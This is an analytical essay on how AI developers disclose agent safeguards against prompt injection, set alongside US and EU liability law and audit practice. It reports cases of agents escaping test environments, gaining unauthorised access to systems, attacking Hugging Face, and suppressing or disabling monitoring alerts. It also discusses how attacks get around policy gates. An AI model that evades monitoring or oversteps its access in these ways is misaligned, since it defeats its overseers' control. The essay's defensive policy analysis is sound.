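Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent, an existing policy gate, on part of the AgentDojo benchmark. A policy gate is software that checks each action an agent proposes against a list of permitted actions. Attacks succeeded 25.8% of the time without the gate. With it, the standard attack succeeded 4.2% of the time, and an attack written to get around the gate succeeded 2.6% of the time.

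These averages come from one small model, three repetitions of the same tasks and one handwritten adaptive attack. The adaptive attack succeeded less often than the standard one, and the researchers suspect its wording also made the agent less likely to obey. In one of the three groups of tasks, no attacks succeeded even without the gate, which lowers every average. In the other two groups, the gate cut the standard attack's success rate from about 39% to about 6%. It also reduced the share of tasks the agent completed under attack from 45.2% to 27.1%.

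Progent's deterministic gate let 4.2% of attacks through. One possible reason is that a language model writes the gate's policy and can widen it during a task. Another is that an attacker may need only actions that the policy permits. In either case, an attack can succeed even when the gate applies its rules perfectly.

He et al. got similar figures without a gate. They trained models to reason about whether each action served the user's task. Six adaptive attacks then succeeded an average of 2.92% of the time against one model and 3.75% against another. The tests differ too much to rank the two defences, but a deployer who saw only 2.6%, 2.92%, 3.75% and 4.2% could not tell which figures belonged to the gate. The important difference is that a gate with a fixed policy limits an attacker to the actions on its list, while an attacker who fools the trained model can use every tool the agent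 has.

### Deterministic rules that cap nothing, and caps that fail

Yang also tested a list of 50 fixed patterns, which missed 85.7% of the dangerous actions. Like an email filter's list of forbidden phrases, it is deterministic but does not bound the dangerous actions that can occur.

A real cap also has gaps. The 100-record limit applies only to the customer database, so the assistant can still open the mailbox and read a spreadsheet of 40,000 customers that somebody emailed to the sales team. Narisetty and colleagues add that policy gates can miss information that leaks indirectly.

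Caps can also fail outright. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains how Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. An outside organisation's test environment was supposed to be isolated, but a configuration mistake had left it connected to the internet. Anthropic found it had largely relied on that one layer of protection, and now asks testers to verify the isolation before every evaluation. In the July 2026 incident involving Hugging Face, isolation failed because of a previously unknown flaw in a service the agents were allowed to use, and OpenAI concluded that "no single control should ever be assumed to be fully robust".

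Even a brief lapse in a cap can greatly increase the number of records exposed. Suppose a faulty update removes the 100-record cap for 1% of the year, or less than four days. About one of the year's 100 successful attacks will fall in that period, and it can expose 100,000 records. The average yearly total rises from 10,000 records to about 110,000.

Occasional checks can't easily rule this out. If an administrator checks the cap at 300 random moments and always finds it working, it could still be off almost 1% of the time, by the rule of three. Continuous monitoring, or a design that refuses all requests when the cap is missing, would be much better evidence.

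### Where the line holds

Since caps can fail too, a sceptic could argue that a bounding control is just a rate-reducing control with a very low failure rate. This objection is partly right. A standard that required developers to certify a cap as unbreakable would require a false statement, and agents will find more of the flaws that break caps as they become more capable.

The distinction is still useful because the two kinds of control fail for different reasons. A filter can fail even when it works as designed, since an attacker only has to find an email that it misclassifies. A cap fails when someone has left a route uncovered, misconfigured the cap or made a programming error. Engineers can look for these faults before an attack, and a fix is usually permanent.

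A standard could classify a control with a thought experiment that compares the worst outcome for a named harm with the control on and off. The experiment assumes that the attacker knows how the control works and can keep trying, and that every judgement the control relies on, by a model or a person, favours the attacker. If the worst outcome is the same in both cases, the control only reduces the rate of that harm.

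| Control | Fixed rule? | Worst outcome under the test | Kind, for that harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email filter | No | Same as without it | Rate-reducing |
| List of forbidden phrases | Yes | Same as without it | Rate-reducing |
| Employee approves each message | No | Same, because the employee approves the wrong one | Rate-reducing |
| Output check for known secrets | Yes | Reworded or encoded secrets still leak | Bounding for exact copies only |
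| Policy gate that a model can widen | Partly | Any action the model will add to the policy | Rate-reducing for those actions |
| Policy gate with a fixed policy | Yes | Only the permitted actions | Bounding |
| Cap of 100 records a day | Yes | 100 records a day from that database | Bounding |

Under this test, human approval is a rate-reducing control, like the filters. It may still be one of the best such controls available, especially if the employee sees few requests and understands them. But a company should not describe it as a limit on damage, because an employee can release the payroll file by approving a single request in a hurry.

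Whether the output check counts as bounding depends on how precisely the developer names the harm. The check limits "exact copies of these three passwords" but not "leaks of confidential information". Most disputes about whether a control is bounding would probably be about how the harm is worded.

### Two specimen entries

Developers would need a different form for each kind of control. An entry for a filter should give the number of failures and the number of trials, because a percentage alone doesn't show how much testing was done. It should also explain how the testers scored unclear cases. In Yang's study, one judge missed 1.4% of dangerous actions if requests for human review counted as catches, and 9.8% if they did not. The entry should also give the exact model version. Yang requested one version of a model and received another in 50 of 112 batches.

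An attack success rate is mostly irrelevant for an access limit. Deployers need to know the size of the limit, what it leaves out, and how to tell if it has stopped working. Testers can check the limit by attempting the forbidden action directly, as in *Bounded Agents*, without having to fool the model first.

All details in these two entries are invented.

**Email filter, version 4.2, tested with assistant model version 7.1 in October 2026**

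- **Harm:** an outsider makes the assistant send mailbox contents out of the company.
- **Effect:** makes this rarer. Does not limit what a successful attacker can take.
- **Fixed attacks:** 12 of 1,200 succeeded with one attempt each (1%; 95% confidence range 0.5% to 1.7%).
- **Adaptive attacks:** testers who could revise their emails succeeded in 3 of 40 scenarios within ten attempts, and in 18 of 40 within 100.
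- **Scoring:** an email that the filter sent for human review counted as a failure of the filter.
- **Other safeguards:** the action monitor was on. These results are for both together, and nobody should multiply them by the monitor's own rate.
- **Not tested:** attachments, images and languages other than English.
- **Worst outcome:** the attacker can obtain any message in the mailbox. The deployer receives no alert.
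- **Updates:** these results do not apply to later versions. The developer will send new ones 14 days before any change.

**Limit on access to customer records, checked in October 2026**

- **Harm:** an outsider uses the assistant to obtain records from the customer database.
- **Effect:** caps the loss at 100 records a day, however many attacks succeed. Does not make attacks rarer.
- **Without the limit:** one incident could expose all 100,000 records.
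- **How it works:** the database counts requests from the assistant's account and refuses the rest. No language model takes part in the decision.
- **Not covered:** customer details in emails, attachments or shared folders, and false statements in summaries.
- **Conditions:** the assistant has only one database account, and that account cannot change the limit.
- **Test:** testers requested a 101st record through each of the assistant's six connected tools. The database refused all six requests.
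- **Lapses:** the limit was off for five hours in March 2026 after a faulty update. The database now refuses every request if the counter stops.
- **Who can change it:** the deployer's administrators. The limit is on by default, and the system logs every change.

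## Does disclosure raise or lower the developer's liability?

A cautious company lawyer would probably not want to publish the specimen entry for the email filter, which admits that a successful attacker can take any message in the mailbox. If a client's tax documents later leak, the client's lawyers can quote the entry to show that the developer knew of the danger. But if the developer has published nothing, those lawyers can argue that it failed to warn people about a danger it had measured, or deceived them.

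Keeping test results private protects a developer less than it seems to, because each side in an American lawsuit can usually obtain the other's relevant internal documents through a process called discovery. The results would show what the developer knew whether or not it had published them, so withholding them mainly deprives it of evidence that it warned anyone. Publishing does help claimants, who need plausible facts before they reach discovery and can get some from the entry. But a developer that wanted no record of the filter's misses would have to stop testing, which would be bad for its customers and hard to defend in court.

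### Warnings and safer designs in US law

Product liability in the United States is mostly state law, much of it made by judges. The American Law Institute summarised it in 1998 in the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*. The Restatement is not binding by itself, but many courts follow it, at least in part. Under the Restatement, a product has a defective design if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and the product is not reasonably safe without that alternative. A product is also defective if reasonable instructions or warnings would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and the product is not reasonably safe without them.

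A good warning is a defense to a claim of failure to warn, but not to a claim of defective design. Where a safer design is reasonable, the Restatement's commentary requires that design over "a warning that leaves a significant residuum of such risks". ISO 14971 similarly ranks safer design above warnings.

The Texas Supreme Court took this approach in 1998 in *Uniroyal Goodrich Tire Co. v. Martinez*. A mechanic put a 16-inch tyre on a 16.5-inch rim, and the tyre exploded and injured him. A label on the tyre warned against that mistake. The court still upheld the finding that the tyre was defective, because the jury had heard evidence of a safer design.

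It is much less clear how a court would apply this to an AI agent. A claimant would probably argue that the block on outside addresses was the safer design. The developer would answer that an assistant unable to write to customers is a different product, and could cite the tests in which agents with bounding designs completed far fewer tasks.

If the developer already sells a cap as an option, leaving it off by default would be harder to justify. If its documentation shows that one incident can expose 100,000 records without the cap and 100 with it, the developer has itself supplied evidence that a safer design was feasible. Disclosure therefore adds legal risk, but it also gives the developer a useful incentive to turn the cap on, which would avoid that risk.

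Product liability may not apply to the email assistant. The Restatement's definition of a product centres on tangible goods, and courts have not settled when software counts. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims against the chatbot company Character Technologies proceed, but that was an early ruling in one case. Courts also generally don't let a business use product liability to recover purely financial losses. A company that lost its payroll file would usually have to sue under its contract with the developer. A written disclosure can matter more there because it helps establish what the company agreed to buy.

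An injured person can also sue for negligence, which requires showing that the developer did not take reasonable care. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, argue that voluntary AI standards already carry legal weight in the United States because courts look to standards and reasonable practice when deciding what care was due. They cite a 1932 case in which a court found a tugboat's owner at fault for not having a working radio. Most tugs did not have one either, but a radio was cheap compared with the cargo it could have saved.

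If a voluntary standard called for a filter's miss rate, a developer who left it out would give claimants an argument, even if every competitor left it out too. Kierans and colleagues go further and conclude that many AI companies already appear to be breaching a duty of care, because they seem to lack the plan NIST's guidance suggests for halting development of an unacceptably risky model. That conclusion is premature, because a departure from a voluntary standard is normally just evidence of negligence that a jury weighs with everything else. Compliance is also only evidence of care.

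### When the deployer receives the warning

Under the learned intermediary doctrine, the manufacturer of a prescription drug can usually meet its duty to warn by telling the doctor about the risks instead of the patient, because the doctor knows the patient and can decide whether the drug is worth the risk. Some courts apply a similar rule to suppliers who sell industrial materials to knowledgeable buyers.

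An AI developer would naturally want courts to treat the deployer like the doctor in the learned intermediary doctrine. The comparison is reasonable in one respect, because the deployer knows what its mailboxes contain and can change the assistant's permissions. But an employer has no professional duty to weigh the risks separately for each employee or client, and a small firm may understand prompt injection no better than its staff do. Courts might well decline to extend the doctrine to office software.

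Even for drugs, the doctrine protects a manufacturer only if its warning to the doctor is adequate. A warning that said only "may have side effects" would give the doctor no way to weigh the risks. A developer that hoped to rely on the deployer's judgement would have a much better case if it disclosed the miss rate, the test conditions and the worst outcome than if it sent only the one-sentence notice that meets ETSI's minimum requirement.

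### Evidence about repairs

American law tries to avoid punishing companies for making their products safer, but mainly after someone has been harmed. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 407, if a defendant takes a measure that would have made an earlier harm less likely, the claimant cannot use that measure to prove negligence, a defect or the need for a warning. Without this rule, companies might leave a dangerous product unrepaired until the lawsuit was over. The court may still admit the evidence for other purposes, such as proving that a precaution was feasible if the defendant disputes its feasibility.

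Suppose the email assistant's developer publishes the filter's miss rate in January, an attacker steals one customer's files on 1 March, and the developer adds a block and a stronger warning on 10 March. The first customer generally cannot use the block or the new warning to prove that the earlier product was defective, but can use the published miss rate, because it came before the theft. If a second customer suffers a leak in April, Rule 407 does not exclude the March changes from that customer's case, because they came before the leak. When a developer updates a product every few weeks, nearly every repair comes after one customer's accident and before another's.

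Rule 407 may also not cover a report on an accident, because many courts treat the report as separate from the repair that follows and may admit the report while excluding the repair. States have their own evidence rules, and California's highest court held in 1974 that the state's version of Rule 407 does not apply to strict product liability. A developer therefore cannot count on Rule 407 to protect an honest account of a weakness, especially one it publishes before anything goes wrong.

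### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Union has decided more of these questions in legislation. Its new Product Liability Directive applies to products marketed from 9 December 2026, a date fixed by the Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026). Member states must have national laws implementing the directive in force by then.

Under the text published by the Council of the European Union, software is explicitly a product, and its manufacturer is liable for defects without proof of fault. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts judge this by what the public at large may expect, taking into account how the manufacturer presented the product, its foreseeable use, and any relevant cybersecurity requirements.

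According to a recital, which is explanatory and not an operative rule, warnings "cannot be considered sufficient to make an otherwise defective product safe", and a manufacturer cannot avoid liability by listing every conceivable side effect. The 2012 European ban on crediting device instructions had a different purpose, because it concerned the manufacturer's own risk calculations. But the recital leaves AI developers in much the same position as the American tyre maker, since a warning carries some weight but is not a complete defence.

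Under the directive, only natural persons can claim, and only for death or injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that they do not use exclusively for work, and the destruction or corruption of data that they do not use professionally. Someone could claim if an assistant deleted their family photographs. If an assistant leaked a company's payroll file, the company probably could not claim, because it is not a natural person and a leak does not destroy or corrupt data. The employees might have separate claims under data protection law.

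For an injury, the directive makes it hard for a developer to benefit from silence. Suppose a patient follows a medication assistant's advice and takes a harmful dose, after malicious text in a web page altered the answer. A claim might proceed like this:

1. The patient presents enough facts to make the claim plausible, and asks the court for the developer's test results.
2. The court orders the developer to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. The developer may have to compile new documents from its records and present them in an understandable form.
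3. If the developer does not comply, the court presumes that the assistant was defective.
4. If it does comply but the technology still makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, the patient has to show only that a defect is likely.
5. The developer may rebut either presumption.

Several familiar defences would not help the developer. An attacker's role in causing the injury does not reduce the patient's compensation. A developer can escape liability if even the most advanced knowledge available anywhere could not have revealed the defect, regardless of what the company itself knew. Prompt injection is too well known for this defence to apply, so a developer would gain nothing under it by avoiding tests.

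The directive also gives some protection to developers who improve their products. A better product or an update does not by itself prove that the older version was defective. Likewise, an entry stating that a filter misses 2% of attacks does not prove a defect, because the court would still have to decide what safety the public may expect. If the filter is a separate product, however, its failure to stop an attack also counts as evidence of a defect. A recital gives the example of a smoke alarm. Courts will have to decide whether missing a single malicious email is like a smoke alarm failing to sound, or whether the public may expect only that a filter catches most attacks.

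Disclosure could matter more between companies. A component's manufacturer is not liable for a defect attributable to the design of the product that contains it. Suppose a filter's documentation warns, "Do not rely on the filter alone if the assistant can write to outside addresses," and another company builds such an assistant with no other protection. The filter's developer could reasonably argue that the fault lay in the assistant's design. That argument would be much weaker if the documentation had said only that the filter "blocks prompt injection".

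Breaking a mandatory disclosure rule could also raise the developer's liability. The court presumes a product is defective if it does not meet mandatory safety requirements meant to protect against the harm that occurred. A claimant might therefore argue that a high-risk AI system was presumptively defective because its instructions left out information that Article 13 of the AI Act requires. Courts have not yet decided whether that duty is such a safety requirement. A developer who ignored only a voluntary standard would not trigger the presumption.

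In 2022, the European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive that would have helped people claim for other kinds of harm, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new AI liability rules in October 2026, while the centre-right thought the AI Act was enough (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). For now, people who suffer only financial loss have to rely mostly on contracts and national law.

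### When public claims and private knowledge differ

Companies have got into trouble more for describing a safeguard as better than they knew it to be than for admitting it was incomplete. The clearest example is Evolv Technologies, which sells AI weapons scanners to schools and other venues. In November 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that Evolv had made false claims about how well its scanners detected weapons and ignored harmless objects. According to the FTC, a scanner at one school missed a seven-inch knife that a student later used to stab another student.

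The FTC objected to Evolv's claims about its weapons scanners. A scanner is a rate-reducing control, so it can be useful even if it misses some knives. In the settlement, Evolv accepted a ban on unsupported claims about its scanners' performance and had to let certain schools cancel their contracts. A settlement creates no precedent, but it seems fairly safe to conclude that if an AI developer's tests show that its filter misses 2% of attacks, its sales staff should not say that the filter stops prompt injection.

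The case against the software company SolarWinds shows why security staff still worry about recording security weaknesses. In December 2020, it became public that hackers had put malicious code into SolarWinds's software updates. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued the company and its chief information security officer, Timothy Brown, in October 2023. The SEC contrasted a statement on the company's website describing good password and access practices with internal presentations and messages in which staff described serious weaknesses.

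American Banker's *SolarWinds and CISO cleared as SEC dismisses lawsuit* reports that industry leaders feared the SEC's approach would "weaponize" honest internal risk assessments and discourage security chiefs from recording vulnerabilities. The fear was understandable because the SEC did quote such documents. But in July 2024 the judge dismissed most of the case and allowed a fraud claim over the website statement to continue. The alleged contradiction between the internal documents and that statement mattered most for the claim.

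The SEC dropped the case in November 2025, before any verdict, "in the exercise of its discretion" and cannot bring the same claims again (SEC, *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown*, 2025). It added that the decision did not necessarily reflect its position on other cases. SolarWinds is therefore weak authority for either side. The outcome may reassure security chiefs somewhat, but the case took two years to end.

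California's suit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November 2026, raises both fears. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, while deliberately leaving out safeguards it uses in its released products. It also alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped the test environment before they attacked Hugging Face. No court has ruled on these allegations.

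Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 incidents of lost control to investigators but had publicly disclosed only 27. The gap is a serious problem for OpenAI if both totals count the same kind of incident, but it may mean much less if investigators used a broader definition. A standard that specified how developers must count incidents would make such disputes easier to settle.

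The complaint also uses OpenAI's own disclosures as evidence against it. The California Attorney General argues that the attack was foreseeable, citing the company's warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks, which go back nearly a decade. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that the state also cites OpenAI's disclosure that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the suit singles out one company for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and that OpenAI has published detailed technical and independent reports since the attack.

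If OpenAI had disclosed before July that its test environments lacked the safeguards in its products and had failed several times, California's claim that the company misled people would probably be weaker. California also claims that the testing was a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that interferes with rights the public shares. That claim would remain, because disclosure would not have made the tests safe, and the disclosure would probably be useful evidence for it.

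The state wants penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants, so the total depends on how a court counts violations. If it counted about 53 undisclosed incidents once for each defendant, the total would be roughly $265,000, a small sum for OpenAI. If it counted each customer who relied on misleading statements as a violation, the total could be enormous. The state also wants OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the alleged violations, which could matter more than the penalties.

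Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June 2026. The state alleges that the company concealed serious risks of ChatGPT and suppressed internal safety warnings, according to the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) lists claims including deceptive practices, negligence, strict liability and fraudulent misrepresentation. A developer that does not disclose a known weakness could therefore face several kinds of claim for the same omission.

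### Whether jurors punish a disclosed risk

Jurors may not treat a disclosure as the law suggests they should. Accounting researchers have studied how jurors respond to disclosures because US auditors must now describe "critical audit matters", the parts of a company's accounts that were especially difficult to audit. An auditor who describes a difficult estimate and then misses a fraud in it is in roughly the same position as a developer who discloses a weak filter and then has a leak. Auditors had feared that jurors would treat the disclosure as proof that the auditor should have caught the fraud.

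*Risk Disclosure Preceding Negative Outcomes* (Brasel, Doxey and colleagues, 2016) found that disclosure can reduce liability. Participants acting as jurors considered a case in which an auditor had failed to detect a fraud. They held the auditor less liable when the auditor had disclosed a critical audit matter, because they thought the investor who was suing could have foreseen the problem. Disclosure had this effect only for misstatements that would have been hard to foresee without it.

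*The Effects of Critical Audit Matter Paragraphs and Accounting Standard Precision on Auditor Liability* (Gimbar, Hansen and Ozlanski, 2016) found that disclosures increased the auditor's liability when the accounting rule was precise, even if they concerned something unrelated to the error. When the rule was imprecise, disclosures made no clear difference.

*The Forewarning Effect of Critical Audit Matter Disclosures Involving Measurement Uncertainty* (Kachelmeier, Rimkus and colleagues, 2020) found that business students, financial analysts and lawyers held the auditor less responsible for a misstatement in an area the auditor had flagged. This supports the idea that a specific warning protects the person who gives it.

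The studies may conflict because the disclosures have two effects. They warn the investor, which helps the auditor, but they also show that the auditor knew of a difficulty, which can hurt the auditor if jurors think a clear rule should have been easy to follow. This is only a plausible explanation, since the studies differ in other ways too. If it is right, disclosure may help AI developers while standards are vague, and help them less once a standard sets an exact requirement that they have failed to meet.

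The comparison also fails for some victims. Like an investor who could have read the audit report before buying shares, a deployer could have read the filter's entry before buying the assistant, so jurors might hold the deployer partly responsible for a leak. But the client whose tax documents leaked never saw the entry and could not have switched the assistant off. Because the warning went to someone else, jurors have little reason to blame the client and may treat the entry only as evidence that the developer knew the filter was incomplete.

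An older experiment suggests that the reason a company gives for accepting a risk can hurt it with jurors as much as admitting the risk does. Viscusi (2000), in *Corporate Risk Analysis*, gave nearly 500 jury-eligible people cases about a carmaker that had left out a safety improvement. Companies that had first compared the improvement's cost with the value of the lives it would save fared no better, and sometimes faced larger punitive awards. This is discouraging because regulators generally want companies to do such analyses. An AI developer who wrote "we did not add the cap because it would reduce sales" could expect a similar reaction.

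A developer should also be careful about withdrawing a disclosure. Vinson, Robertson and Cockrell (2019) found that mock jurors judged an auditor more negligent when it had dropped a critical audit matter from its report than when it had kept the matter in. If OpenAI removed an "Elevated Risk" label from a feature and an attack then succeeded through that feature, the company would have to explain why it had stopped warning people.

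None of these experiments involved AI, and reading a short case alone is a poor substitute for sitting through a trial and deliberating with eleven other jurors. The experiments are enough to reject the claim that jurors always punish disclosure, but they don't show that disclosure is legally safe for a developer.

### How to describe a filter or a cap

The wording of a disclosure affects which legal risk a developer takes on. The table gives four ways to describe the email assistant's safeguards. Its legal assessments are inferences from the rules and cases above, since courts have decided very little about statements like these.

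| Statement | Where it helps | Where it hurts |
|---|---|---|
| "Our filter stops prompt injection" | Nowhere, if tests show misses | Claims of deception, and a higher expectation of safety |
| "The assistant may be vulnerable to prompt injection" | Shows that the developer gave some warning | Easy to call inadequate if the developer knew the failure rate |
| "The filter makes attacks rarer. Testers succeeded in 18 of 40 scenarios within 100 attempts, and could take any message" | Claims of failure to warn and deception | Shows knowledge, and invites the question of why there was no cap |
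| "The database releases at most 100 records a day to the assistant" | Shows that the developer limited the damage | Becomes false if the cap lapses |

The second statement is riskier than it looks, though most lawyers would probably choose it. In 2021 a federal appeals court allowed investors to sue Alphabet, Google's parent company, over filings that described privacy and security failures as possibilities. The investors alleged that executives already knew about a flaw that had exposed users' data. The case concerned securities law, and the court decided only whether it could continue, but the reasoning applies fairly naturally to a developer who writes "may be vulnerable" after watching testers succeed in 18 scenarios.

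Naming the kind of control helps with the third statement. If the developer has said that the filter only makes attacks rarer, a customer cannot easily claim to have understood it as a limit on damage. The developer should also record why it did not add a cap. It might write, for example, that customers need the assistant to reply to outside addresses, and that the version without that function completed 40% fewer of their tasks. If the figure is true, this would be a respectable answer to a claim of defective design.

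A statement about a cap needs the most care because it is definite. Customers may reasonably rely on "at most 100 records a day" when they decide what to put in the database, so a lapse could breach the contract or make the statement misleading. The specimen entry reduces that risk by stating the cap's conditions, exclusions and lapses. A developer who is not confident enough to promise the limit should not call it a cap.

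A specific and accurate disclosure seems likely to lower a developer's liability for failure to warn and for deception, and to leave its liability for bad design about the same or slightly higher. This usually leaves a developer with a reasonably designed product better off, but one with a badly designed product may rationally prefer not to disclose, which is an argument for making disclosure compulsory.

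### Whether the law should protect disclosures

A legislature could reduce the remaining fear with a safe harbour, a rule that protects a company from some legal consequence if it meets stated conditions. The details matter because the rule could protect the disclosure, or it could protect the company from liability for the harm.

Kierans and colleagues propose the broader sort of protection, in which limits on liability are tied to certification. Their model is the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which caps what the US nuclear industry must pay after an accident. They think such a cap could persuade AI developers to accept demanding documentation rules that Congress might never make compulsory. They also argue that good documentation lowers the liability of responsible developers, and cite research in which judges, lawyers and insurers in the nuclear sector reached a similar view about governance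 records.

The main weakness of capping liability is that it does not limit the actual harm. Victims or taxpayers bear whatever losses the company does not cover. A developer with capped liability also has less reason to spend money on controls that limit harm, so the law could improve documentation while making the product less safe. An independent certifier could guard against this, but only if it examined the safeguards as well as the documents.

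The Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act, a bill that Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, comes closer to a safe harbour for disclosure. It would protect AI developers from civil liability when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their products, if the developers publish information including their models' known limitations and failure modes. Reckless developers would lose the protection. The bill follows the reasoning of the learned intermediary doctrine but goes much further. A drug company that warns doctors properly can still be liable for a defective drug, whereas a patient injured by a badly designed AI assistant might be able to sue only the doctor.

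Congress tried something narrower in 1998, when companies were reluctant to tell customers which of their computer systems might fail at the start of 2000. Under the Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act, a claimant generally could not use a company's qualifying disclosure to prove the truth of its contents. The claimant could still prove the defect with other evidence, and the protection did not cover statements a company made in bad faith. The Act is a good precedent for prompt injection because it concerned known software weaknesses that companies had to discuss before anyone suffered harm, although the year 2000 problem, unlike prompt injection, had a deadline and a fix.

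A similar rule for AI could prevent claimants from treating a required entry as an admission that the product was defective. They could still obtain the underlying test results and use the entry to show that the company's advertising contradicted it. The rule would protect an entry only if it included the number of trials, the attacker assumed and the worst outcome, and if the developer had updated it after any material change. A general disclaimer such as "no security measure is perfect" would not be protected.

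Even the broader proposals would be harder to adopt in the European Union. The new directive bars contracts and national laws from limiting or excluding a manufacturer's liability to an injured person, and the Council of the European Union's text specifically rules out financial ceilings. A member state could not offer immunity from these claims in return for disclosure unless the EU changed the directive. Regulators could still reduce fines for companies that promptly reported a weakness, and developers and deployers could agree by contract how to share the cost of a disclosed risk between themselves.

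The narrow rule would probably change incentives only modestly. The test results would still be available in discovery, so a developer's exposure at trial would be almost the same. The rule would mainly remove the lawyers' best argument for vague wording, which may be worthwhile because disclosures usually end up vague. It would not affect a developer that had never measured its filter's miss rate, so the standard would also have to require the test.

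## Can an auditor check the disclosure, and how much can be published?

If a law protects honest disclosures, someone has to be able to tell which ones are honest. An auditor can only check a disclosure that makes claims specific enough to be wrong. "No safeguard is perfect" doesn't, but if a developer writes "version 4.2 of the filter missed 12 of 1,200 attacks in a named test in October 2026", anyone with access to the records could find out whether the version, count, test or date is wrong.

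Accountants already audit controls that sometimes fail, and their methods apply fairly well to AI safeguards. Deciding how much of the result to publish is harder, because a list of weaknesses may also help attackers.

### Controls that work only if the customer does its part

Companies that outsource payroll or data storage want assurance about the supplier's controls, but a supplier with 1,000 customers can't host a separate audit for each one. Instead, it hires one independent accountant and gives every customer the report. ISAE 3402, an international standard, applies to such reports when the supplier's controls affect its customers' financial accounts. SOC 2, from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, is for reports on security and related matters. Under either, a "type 1" report covers the design of the controls on one date, and a "type 2" report also covers whether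 they worked over a period, often six or twelve months.

Some of these controls depend on the customer. For example, a payroll supplier can remove a former manager's access only if the customer reports that the manager has left. Auditors call the controls that customers must operate "complementary user entity controls", and the supplier lists them in its description of the service. The supplier's auditor then states that the supplier's controls meet their objectives if customers operate theirs, and that the auditor has not tested the customers' controls. A customer's own auditor can test the controls on the list.

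The email assistant would need a similar list. The cap of 100 records a day holds only if the assistant has a single database account and that account cannot change the limit. If the deployer sets up the accounts, both conditions belong on the deployer's list. The deployer can check both, as it can the assumptions of use in ISO 26262.

A developer could abuse the list by assigning its hardest problems to the deployer. For example, writing "The deployer checks every message before the assistant sends it" would make the developer's audit easier while leaving the deployer with an impossible job. Stating the risk with and without the deployer's steps, as the machinery rules suggest, would discourage this.

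The same difficulty arises with the developer's own suppliers. If the assistant runs on another company's model, the auditor can either examine that company's controls too or exclude them and say so. A small developer can't make a large AI company accept an audit, so most reports would probably exclude the model. Those reports would cover the filter and the permissions, but not how easily an email that gets past the filter can fool the model.

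### How an audit report records a failure

A type 2 report lists the auditor's tests and their results. Under ISAE 3402, the auditor must report the sample size and the number and nature of any deviations, even after concluding that the supplier met the objective overall. This is very close to requiring a report of how many times a filter failed and in how many trials.

Suppose the developer claims the database never releases more than 100 records a day to the assistant, but the logs show the limit was off for five hours in March. If another control covered the gap, the auditor might give a clean opinion and list the lapse as a deviation. If no other control covered it, the auditor would probably give a qualified opinion, which in effect means that the controls worked all year except for this one during those hours. Failures that affect most of the service lead to an adverse opinion, and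 an auditor without enough evidence declines to give any opinion.

The qualified opinion is a useful precedent because it lets an auditor report a failed control without rejecting the other controls. Its main weakness is that the supplier largely chooses the controls. A developer could get a clean opinion on the claim "we test our filter every quarter" even if the filter did badly in those tests.

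For a filter, the developer also has to define failure in advance. A single miss disproves a claim that the filter "stops prompt injection", but an auditor can check a claim that it misses at most 2% of the attacks in a named test by running that test. Without a threshold, an auditor can confirm that the developer measured the filter's performance, but not that the result was good enough.

### What happened when companies had to report weak controls

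Since 2002, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act has required managers of US public companies to report whether their controls over financial reporting work. At larger companies, the auditor also gives a separate opinion on those controls. A material weakness is a flaw in the controls that creates a reasonable possibility of missing a material error in the accounts, even if no error has occurred. In that respect, it closely resembles an incomplete mitigation.

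Companies have often failed to report these weaknesses in time. *How Effective Is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?* (Rice and Weber, 2012) studied companies that later restated their accounts because of errors linked to weak controls. Only about a third had reported the weakness while the accounts were wrong, and the share fell over time. Companies that needed to raise outside capital were less likely to report one. Some of the companies that didn't report a weakness may not have known about it, since weaknesses are much easier to see after a restatement.

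In *Does SOX 404 Have Teeth?* (2015), Rice, Weber and Wu found that shareholder lawsuits and the departure of managers and auditors were more likely after a restatement if the company had already reported the weakness. They suggest that managers who had reported it could no longer plausibly claim ignorance. Those companies may also have had worse problems. Still, the finding is real-world evidence for lawyers' fear about AI disclosures, and it is less reassuring than the juror experiments, which had mixed results.

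Studies disagree about whether weak controls raise a company's costs before anything goes wrong. Ashbaugh-Skaife, Collins and colleagues (2009) found that a company's cost of equity, roughly the return its shareholders demand, rose or fell by 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points when an auditor confirmed that its controls had worsened or improved. Ogneva, Subramanyam and Raghunandan (2007) found no clear link between weak controls and the cost of equity after accounting for other differences between companies. If the first result is right, companies gain from fixing a weakness and having an auditor confirm it, an incentive that an AI standard should also create.

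Auditors seem to find problems that companies miss. Bedard and Graham (2011) studied confidential audit files from smaller public companies and found that auditors had detected about three quarters of the control deficiencies that remained unfixed, mostly by testing the controls. This suggests that a duty to disclose works poorly without outside testing, and that a regulator should penalise a known but unreported weakness more heavily than a reported one.

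### Conformity assessment for AI

ETSI refers readers to a companion document, TS 104 216, for guidance on checking whether an AI system meets ETSI's December 2025 standard. The companion document was still in development in January 2026, according to the public-sector news service Wired-Gov.

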